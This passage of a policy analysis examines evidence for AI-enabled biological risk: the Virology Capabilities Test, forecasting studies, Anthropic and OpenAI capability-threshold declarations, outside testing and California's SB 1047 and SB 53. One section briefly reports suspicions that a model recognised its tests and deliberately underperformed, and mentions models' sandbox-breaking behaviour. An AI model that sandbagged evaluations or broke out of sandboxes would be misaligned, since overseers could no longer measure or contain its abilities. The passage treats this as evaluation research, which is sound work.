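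The VCT doesn't test the other steps of an attack, so its results can't settle disagreements about how hard those steps are. Ho and Berg cite virologists who point out that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. People worried about AI can answer that quite a few people already work in such laboratories.

SecureBio stated several of these limits itself. It wrote that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", because all the techniques in it are standard methods that scientists use for beneficial research. It said that later studies would examine whether AI improves results in laboratories. A model can also be very good at answering questions and still have changed little in practice. When SecureBio asked some of the test's contributors whether a model that matched their performance would speed up their work, almost all expected large gains,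 but none of them used language models at work.

Ho and Berg still rate the VCT as substantially more informative than the other two biology benchmarks that companies reported most often. One of these, LAB-Bench, includes a section that asks models to find errors inserted into published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. They think the other, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, often reads like a science quiz. They say that beating experts on the VCT lends "special credibility" to the idea that models could help amateurs, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from question tests. The high score removes the reassurance that a low one would have given, but it does not show that the risk has arrived.

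### The case for treating the ability as dual-use

The paper's policy argument rests on the point that good troubleshooting helps anyone who works with viruses, whatever their purpose. Expert-level help with virology methods "should itself be considered a highly dual-use technology", meaning one with both beneficial and harmful applications, according to the paper as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*. SecureBio proposes that models open to the public should not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, while researchers at legitimate institutions should keep access. The paper doesn't claim to have measured an increase in attacks or in anyone's capacity to carry one out.

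As a reason for caution, Donoughe told TIME that many past attempts to make a biological weapon failed partly because the people involved lacked the right expertise. But his examples concern the full range of expertise, including hands-on skill, and the VCT tests only part of that range.

The argument for restricting public access is still fairly strong, because the restriction is narrow. Few members of the public need expert advice on growing the most dangerous viruses, so even a modest chance that such advice helps an attacker could justify withholding it. The same reasoning would not justify delaying or banning the release of a whole model, because the drawbacks are much greater and the size of the risk matters more.

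Models had outperformed the experts many months before anyone had a test that could confirm it, and the announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives this as a reason for more rigorous assessment before launch. This may be the best-supported policy inference from the VCT, because it assumes only that the ability is worth knowing about and doesn't depend on how many attacks would follow.

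### From the paper to Congress

The claim changed most in its first few days. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter said the results suggest AI has surpassed human experts "in practical virology knowledge". It reported the scores, called the test a "benchmark" and noted that the experts answered within their own specialties. It was less precise about the consequences, saying that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had added new safeguards as a result of the paper. TIME reported only that xAI had published a framework in February in which the company said it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards in future.

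TIME was the first to report the study, in Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The article gives the scores correctly and describes the questions, but its headline implies that the contest took place in a laboratory, and its text calls the study an analysis of models' ability "to actually conduct virology lab work". It also says that bad actors could now use models to walk them through creating viruses without the usual training, a claim about novices that the study had not tested. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told TIME that many more people with much less training would be able to manipulate viruses. He called for a legal requirement to evaluate new models before release.

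The trade publication eWeek wrote that AI had outperformed virologists "in specialized laboratory tasks", although its next paragraph described the benchmark accurately. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident database with an entry titled *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The summary mentions that the models did better on troubleshooting tests, but someone who sees only the title, which appears under the OECD's name, would miss that.

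Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the strongest claim, writing in AI Frontiers that publicly available models "increase biorisk by orders of magnitude". They reason that until now a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had the relevant skills, and that chatbots make those skills available to hundreds of millions of people. Taken literally, that multiplies the number of capable people by around a million. The calculation works only if having a chatbot is roughly equivalent to having trained at a top virology programme, and the VCT can't establish that. Hendrycks and Hiscott concede that no freely available model could create and release a lethal virus on behalf of a user with no expertise. They also argue that companies should start building safeguards before anyone proves the danger, because safeguards take months to build, and this advice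 doesn't depend on the calculation.

Some of the lost qualifications had returned by the time the result reached Congress. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told a House subcommittee on 17 December 2025 that a benchmark of virology knowledge showed that "some LLMs now outperform expert virologists" (Pannu 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). Her wording made clear that the result came from a benchmark, that it assessed knowledge, and that only some models did better. She left out the scores and the fact that the experts had worked alone, but she cited the test as one of several signs of progress, not as proof of uplift. Her recommendations were correspondingly moderate. She called for resources for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track models with benchmarks and evaluations, and for legislation on gene synthesis,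 which would be worth having regardless of how models score.

It is hard to say how much the VCT influenced the members. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its year, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say that speakers referred to the test throughout the hearing. But the excerpts the House Energy and Commerce Committee published in *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* cover gene synthesis screening, outbreak detection and defensive uses of AI, and none mentions the test.

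Other writers kept the qualifications. *AI and biological risk*, a forum post, says that models outperform 94% of expert virologists in a troubleshooting test on questions within the experts' own sub-areas. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, in which a developer presents its own high-scoring model, says the VCT measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". The Hindustan Times reported the scores alongside the later laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks.

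### SecureBio as tester and adviser

Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio, which publishes the test, also licenses evaluations to several leading AI companies, assesses models before release and supplies lists of dangerous topics for filtering training data. It has a research contract with CAISI and is part of a contract to provide biology tests for the EU's AI Office. In 2025 it gave a national security briefing on what frontier models can do, briefed CAISI staff working on biology standards and presented to a technical advisory committee of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls.

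Some of this overlap is hard to avoid, because few people understand both virology and AI testing, and officials who want a score explained will usually ask the people who designed the test. But officials may then hear about the test's importance from an organisation whose income and reputation depend partly on that importance. An official with no other adviser could easily learn more about the score than about the objections to it.

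Mueller and Donoughe of SecureBio write that it "remains an open question" how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk, and they list answering it among their priorities for 2026. A published summary of a talk by a SecureBio staff member, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, makes a stronger claim. It says the team validated AI-generated protocols in a laboratory, "confirming these capabilities translate to real-world applications". If a protocol works when SecureBio's own scientists test it, that is evidence that the model can write a sound protocol, but not that a beginner could follow it or would choose it over a bad one.

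The VCT can show that a model answers virology questions well, but that is only the first part of an argument for export controls on chips. Anyone making that argument would also have to show that the controls would prevent a particular developer from building such a model, and that the model would add to the danger from those already available.

### What forecasters thought a high score would mean

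*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) was the most ambitious attempt to convert a VCT score into a level of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the specialists, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

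Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it under each of 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some level of ability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Matching the best team is harder than beating individuals because team members can correct each other's mistakes.

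The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% without any assumption about AI performance, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030.

Nobody knew at the time how well teams would do. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure this, and Williams and colleagues ran the comparison after collecting the forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, o3 already matched the top team in April 2025. Donoughe co-authored both the forecasting study and the VCT paper, so the forecasts are not an entirely independent check on the test's importance.

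The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% reflects median opinion, not a measured effect of AI. Because the event is so rare, no single year could show whether the estimate was right. If the true risk in 2028 were 1.5%, there would still be a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic.

A forecaster who expects AI to match the top team in the 2030s, and who has to imagine it happening by early 2026, will probably also picture AI advancing faster in every other respect. Part of the extra risk in the forecast may come from that wider progress. The actual result did not necessarily come with the same progress, so it would be wrong to assume that the risk jumped to 1.5% on the day o3 passed. The forecasters also underestimated how fast models would improve on the test, which gives some reason to doubt that they knew what such an improvement would mean.

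The press again shortened the claim. Perrigo (2025) wrote in TIME's *In the Loop* that AI's latest progress might have made human-caused pandemics "five times more likely" than a year earlier. The article hedged the claim, but it presented two estimates of risk in 2028, one with an assumption and one without, as a change over time. A longer version of the TIME story, reposted by Wish Pittsburgh, was more careful and warned that very rare events are especially difficult to forecast.

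The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a different scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Supporters of screening can fairly cite this as informed opinion, but the warning about the 1.5% estimate also applies to the 0.4%.

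The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters about the laboratory trial of novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of them slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results. They also predicted that the likelihood of an outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. In the earlier study, a high score on a written test was associated with a fivefold rise in forecast risk. The two exercises differ in timing and wording, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, but it is odd for a written test to change the estimate more than a large measured effect in a laboratory would.

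## Company statements that risk cannot be ruled out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are published policies that tie a model's safeguards to its test results. Both set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. In 2025 both companies applied the stronger safeguards for biology while stating that they did not know whether the model had reached the threshold. Some of those who cited the decisions mentioned the safeguards but left out the companies' uncertainty.

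### From a score to a declaration

Anthropic defines its thresholds in words. The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. No test measures this ability directly, so Anthropic chooses tests that stand in for parts of it and sets a pass mark for each.

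In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic says that a low test score can show that a model is below a threshold. Showing that a model has reached the threshold takes a much higher score on harder tests, usually trials with people, and a model can easily land in between. When it announced the new safeguards, Anthropic explained that it must apply the stricter standard both to models that have reached a threshold and to models it has not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. An ASL-3 label can therefore mean either that the company found a dangerous ability or that it could not rule one out.

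### The trial on planning a weapons acquisition

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For the trial behind the 2.53-fold result, the company hired outside participants through two contractors. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

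The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. The 2.53 ratio is the second average divided by the first. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70. All participants made critical failures, errors serious enough to stop the plan from working, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer.

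The trial was one of several tests, and they did not agree.

| Test of Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's pass marks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plan trial | Up to 2.8 times the control group is acceptable; 5 times or more is significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
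| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the mark, as was the previous model |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is below 2.8, the level that Anthropic had said would keep risk acceptable, so on a literal reading the model passed. But Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", which seems right with groups this small. If the 13 points describe the spread among participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7, so the true figure could easily have been above 2.8.

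The upper pass mark is harder to defend. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative mark was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two groups' averages, the highest possible result was 0.75. So with a control score that high, the trial could have cleared the model or been inconclusive, but it could not have shown that the model was dangerous by Anthropic's own standard.

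Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3 protection, and that it might remove the safeguards if later work showed they were unnecessary. It described written trials as substantially weaker proxies for a real attempt, which also depends on tacit knowledge, materials and persistence, and said it was unsure how gains on such tests translate into the real world. Its only laboratory evidence at the time was a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic procedures. The pilot showed no uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for Claude to help.

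In the same post, Anthropic presents the trial as an update to a 2023 experiment, evidently RAND's, that found no significant difference between plans written with and without a chatbot. Models had improved since then, but RAND tested chatbots with their safeguards on and Anthropic tested with safeguards removed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from better models.

### ChatGPT agent

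Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites, run software and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI wrote in its system card that it was treating the launch as High as a precaution, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company "can't say for sure", but that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been deeply irresponsible. The protections included training the agent to refuse dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review.

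OpenAI gave the agent a High rating even though it performed similarly to earlier models such as o3, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the AI safety blog ailabwatch. In June, OpenAI had still described High as a level that o3's successors would reach. The company may have become less willing to accept the same doubt, or it may have worried about what a model could do with a browser and a terminal. Both would be sensible reasons for caution, but neither is a measurement of how much the agent helps a novice, and OpenAI gave no ratio comparable to Anthropic's 2.53 with the rating.

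### Where the thresholds stood in November 2026

Over the following sixteen months both companies moved from doubt to something close to assertion.

| Date | Model | The company's position on biology |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Unable to rule out ASL-3 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (its "thinking" version) | Treated as High |
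| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 family | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Has CB-1 capabilities; falls short of CB-2 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Determined to meet High; Critical not declared |

For GPT-5, OpenAI followed the example of ChatGPT agent explicitly, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still has the company "treating" its models as High. By November the verb had changed. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's new card: "we determined" that both models meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. (In cybersecurity OpenAI rates them Critical, the level above.)

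Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 means that it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The card's summary gives no score for either verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised threshold for novel weapons, so verdicts on such weapons from before and after that month may rest on slightly different criteria. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released later in September, is a separate model, so the CB-1 verdict on Mythos 5.1 does not automatically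 apply to it.

OpenAI's test results show more clearly how a company concludes that it cannot rule out risk. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI did no new training for it and changed only what the model will answer and who can use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, the same underlying model scored 15 points higher with looser refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right.

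OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer, because refusals may hide knowledge. This adjustment raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 78.3% to 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80% for High, and the model passed the threshold on three of four tests with the adjustment. The adjustment is cautious, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. It suits a company deciding whether to keep its safeguards on. The unadjusted score also matters for judging what the model can teach a novice.

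OpenAI used stronger wording for GPT-6.2 without stronger test results. On thezvi's reading of the system card, scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly from GPT-6 Astra, while results on the tests for Critical improved slightly overall. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements in its own evaluation, but SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two pandemic scientists who tried to get new threat ideas from a version without safeguards and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. In Sequitur's newest test, the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, and OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

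OpenAI is preparing for the Critical threshold in biology by working through four detailed scenarios. Thezvi doubts that the GPT-6.2 models have reached it, but he is not confident because he suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found more signs than before that the model recognises when it is being evaluated. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the same in its November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Uneven ability would explain the mixed results equally well, so Thezvi's suspicion is only a guess. If it is correct, low scores can no longer rule out a risk, and companies will have to keep saying "cannot rule out" indefinitely.

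The change from "cannot rule out" to "could meaningfully help" is substantial. It may well be justified, since models have improved a great deal since Claude Opus 4. But none of the tests described above had a beginner work in a laboratory with a 2026 model. The companies are inferring from written answers, simulations and expert opinion that the models could help a person.

### How others cited the declarations

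*Risky Business*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security think tank in Washington, describes OpenAI as "classifying" ChatGPT agent as "having" High capability. OpenAI had written that it would "treat" the launch as High, which describes the company's behaviour rather than the model. The paper's next sentence mostly corrects this by explaining that OpenAI believes there is a risk and is taking a precautionary approach, but it does not mention that evidence of High capability was missing.

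*OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), from the news site Semafor, explains the model's risk rating by reporting that the agent could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The quoted words are OpenAI's, but OpenAI used them to say that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this. The article's first sentence is milder than its headline, stating only that the model may raise the risk.

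A month before that, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) had described Anthropic's safeguards as a response to the potential risk of Claude Opus 4 spreading biological and nuclear threats. The word "potential" is fair, but the mention of nuclear threats comes from the scope of the safeguards, which cover all CBRN weapons, while the test results Anthropic published were about biology. The US National Nuclear Security Administration runs the nuclear tests and shares only high-level results with Anthropic, which doesn't publish them.

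These small edits change how a policymaker can use the declaration. A legislator can fairly argue that if a developer cannot rule out a catastrophic use of its product, the law should require it to keep safeguards in place. But the declaration does not prove that chatbots help novices build weapons, because the company made it as a precaution.

### Advertising and expense

When a company says its model is dangerously capable, it is also claiming that the model is capable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model in the world for scientists, and much of what helps a scientist would also help an attacker. Companies sell restricted versions too, and customers for the first GPT-Rosalind included Amgen and Moderna. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm, an executive at the security firm Zero Networks,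 calls that model's release partly "competitive, plain and simple", although he was referring to being first to market, not to the biology rating.

The safeguards also have drawbacks for the companies. Anthropic reported that those on Claude Opus 4 required moderate extra computing, and it expected them to block some legitimate questions. By 2026, Claude Fable 5 was handing flagged biology requests to a less capable model, which made Fable 5 unavailable for some professional research and drug development, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut these handovers by about 85% in August but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In November, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about another 40% compared with Fable 5.1.

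Publicity alone is unlikely to explain why a company says that risk cannot be ruled out, because that label keeps biologists who would pay for its best model from using it. The lost revenue also gives the company a reason to set the score that counts as dangerous slightly too high, or to loosen a filter slightly too early. Outsiders would find either harder to notice than an exaggerated warning.

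### Outside checks

Anthropic hired Deloitte to grade the 2025 trial and to question the Claude models for three days. Deloitte's specialists found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the pathway to a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. The company also gives the US testing body CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) access to models before release, under voluntary arrangements. It shares its complete assessment with its outside testers but withholds some biology pass marks and results from the public, so other researchers cannot fully check how it reached its conclusion.

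OpenAI has allowed SecureBio to test models with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, including GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The results of outside tests still need checking. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI lowered one of SecureBio's published scores for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the comparison models had not.

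## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on the dangers of the most advanced AI models, and California's legislature passed both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Both bills covered biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems committing serious crimes on their own. Between the two decisions, SecureBio published the VCT, and Anthropic and OpenAI put stronger safeguards on models whose biological risks they could not rule out. This new evidence may not explain why Newsom signed the second bill, because Wiener had also dropped the first bill's most demanding requirements, and the new test results play a fairly small part in the legislative record.

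### The harms in SB 1047

SB 1047 built its duties around the term "critical harm". As the bill stood in June 2024, this meant any of the following:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that causes mass casualties
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from an AI model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it
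- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a hearing analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the computing threshold at roughly ten times the amount used to train any existing model. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol naming tests that would give "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If such a risk remained after training, the developer could not have released the model.

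The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, wanted to remove the $500 million figure because developers would find it extremely hard to assess in early testing. This complaint was fair, because a hacking exercise records whether a model got into a system, and converting that result into a dollar figure for damage requires a separate estimate of what the attacker would do next.

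Earlier versions of the bill counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, which is close to a legal definition of uplift. The Assembly committee thought this excluded too many harms. For example, if an autonomous robot stabbed several people, its maker could argue that the harm didn't count because anyone can use a knife. The committee replaced the wording with an exception for harms caused by information that is "otherwise publicly accessible".

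That changed the test from whether the model makes a person more capable to whether the information is already public. A chatbot that guided a beginner through published papers might have fallen within the exception however much it helped, although the MIT classroom exercise of 2023 had raised concerns about similar help. The committee called its solution imperfect, partly because it didn't address online information generated by an AI model, and Wiener promised to keep working on it.

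The legislature softened the bill further before it reached Newsom. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kohler (2024) reports that "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" and that the state had less power to act before any harm occurred. The new standard was easier to meet with the tests available, because a developer can show that it took care without proving that its model is safe.

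### Test results in the case for SB 1047

Wiener made the clearest appeal to test results. In a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) reproduced for an April hearing, he said that safety testing by developers and independent auditors suggested current models did not yet have hazardous capabilities, but that they displayed "warning signs" that substantially larger models might have them. He did not name a test, model or score.

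It is unclear which results he meant. The RAND and OpenAI studies published that January both fit the first half of his claim. RAND's study does not support the second half, and OpenAI's supports it only if Marcus was right that the biologists' gain in accuracy was real.

Wiener's argument for the 10^26 threshold relied on computing power instead. He wrote that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with the computing used to train them, while performance on any individual task is less predictable. Helping someone make a weapon is an individual task, so his concession applies to the abilities the bill was about. He used this uncertainty to argue for testing, since without tests nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models. That is a good reason to require tests even when there is little evidence of danger, but a weaker reason to make developers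 build in a shutdown before they have a model to test.

The Assembly committee also acknowledged that the bill concerned future models, which it described as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It considered a critical harm caused by GPT-4 "possible, but unlikely".

The committee did use some numbers when it considered modified models. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until somebody had retrained it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that brought a model under the bill. OpenAI had trained GPT-4, according to leaked figures, on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth as much text. The committee doubted that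 a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes. Its comparison shows how little text is needed to alter a model, which matters a great deal for open-weight models, but it doesn't show that the altered model would be dangerous.

Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of its suggested amendments. Kohler quotes the company as saying that its work with biodefence and cyber experts showed a trend towards serious misuse, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". Anthropic was asking legislators to trust research they could not read, as Amodei had in his testimony the year before. Its estimate covered about September 2025 to September 2027. The two statements are not worded identically, but after another year of research the earliest date was almost the same as Amodei's, and the latest was more than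 a year after his.

### Expert opinion

Most of the evidence in the two committees' analyses consists of expert statements. Both analyses quote a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. They also quote the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Assembly analysis opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that financial incentives discourage effective oversight.

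Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, supported the bill. Hinton told the Senate committee that the risks were "very real". Bengio called the bill a bare minimum for effective regulation and noted that it required developers to have safety protocols without dictating which tests they should use.

Their judgement deserves weight, since they understand the technology unusually well. But neither Hinton's statement nor the extinction statement cites a measurement of how much a model can help a would-be attacker. People who agreed about the danger also disagreed about the bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the extinction statement, but his company opposed SB 1047.

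The opponents had little data either. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told the Senate committee that the bill was about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The committee replied that leading academics and executives had publicly said otherwise, which was also an appeal to opinion.

Several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill, including former Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticized the evidence most carefully. Kohler reports that she argued the bill imposed "premature requirements" based on an underdeveloped science of AI safety and focused on hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks.

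Lofgren was right that the science of testing AI models was immature. Amodei had told senators much the same in 2023, yet early versions of SB 1047 required tests good enough to give reasonable assurance. Lofgren's preference for focusing on demonstrable risks is less convincing, because nobody can demonstrate a catastrophe in advance. Researchers can demonstrate some of the steps towards one, but in 2024 they had hardly begun to do so in laboratories.

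### Objections that did not depend on the evidence

Many of the objections would have applied even if a test had shown a model was dangerous. OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with national security risks such as weapons proliferation. Google, Meta and several trade associations predicted that regulating how companies develop models, rather than harmful uses, would hold back innovation. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers could be liable for misuse by people they did not control.

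Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, worried mainly about open models. She expected programmers to avoid building on a model that its developer might have to shut down, and she thought academic and public sector researchers would suffer most. Wiener addressed part of this concern with amendments that limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control.

The business groups also pointed out that early versions of the bill asked developers to judge whether a model had hazardous capabilities before training it, when there was no model to test. The Senate committee answered that a developer only had to determine whether it could make that judgement, and would have to take precautions if it couldn't. The Assembly committee agreed that the provision was confusing and removed the exemption it led to.

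| Basis of the argument | For SB 1047 | Against SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Wiener cited "warning signs" in unnamed tests; Anthropic cited its own unpublished work | Lofgren said the science was underdeveloped |
| Opinion about the risk | Hinton, Bengio and the open letters | The Chamber of Progress called the threats imagined |
| Neither | Wiener doubted that Congress would act; companies had already promised similar precautions | OpenAI wanted federal rules; Li feared for open models; business groups cited cost and liability |

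### What Newsom asked for

Newsom accepted in his veto message that the risks were real. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that the state had no role. But he wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he wanted any solution to be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted the message at length.

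The second phrase seems to call for evidence of how quickly abilities are changing, as well as what they are now. Wiener had offered rough evidence of this kind in his argument from computing power, but he included no biology or hacking results.

Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous. His other objection was that the bill did not consider whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. Newsom gave no more data for his prediction about smaller models than Wiener had given for his.

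Newsom's demand for evidence was reasonable but hard for legislators to meet, because the companies held most of the relevant test results and had no general duty to publish them. SB 1047 would have made some of those records public in redacted form, so the veto postponed one source of the evidence he said he wanted.

### The working group's draft and final report

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to recommend an approach. Its three leaders were Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released its final report on 17 June.

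The final report recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, and gave search engines as an example of what to compare models with. Its first-listed author, Rishi Bommasani, had also co-written the 2024 paper with the six-step framework.

Two of the test-based statements in the final report, one about hacking and one about biology, date from after the draft. The Assembly committee quotes both.

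Google's statement concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out shortly after the draft. Google reported that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, and thought a revised version might reach the critical level within a few months. A model at that level could significantly assist high-impact cyberattacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more.

OpenAI's statement came from the April 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations indicated the models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected its models to cross that threshold soon.

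These statements were closer to the "trajectory analysis" Newsom had asked for than anything in the SB 1047 debate, because each company compared a current model with a stated danger level and said where it expected its next model to be. But each reported that its current model had not reached that level. The quoted passages give conclusions without scores, and neither compares people using the model with people using the internet.

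The biology statement was also less new than its date suggests. OpenAI introduced it with the words "As we wrote in our deep research system card", referring to a card for an AI research tool that it had published in February 2025, before the working group's draft. The final report therefore cited a more recent source for a judgement on biology that OpenAI had already published. The Google statement was more clearly an addition.

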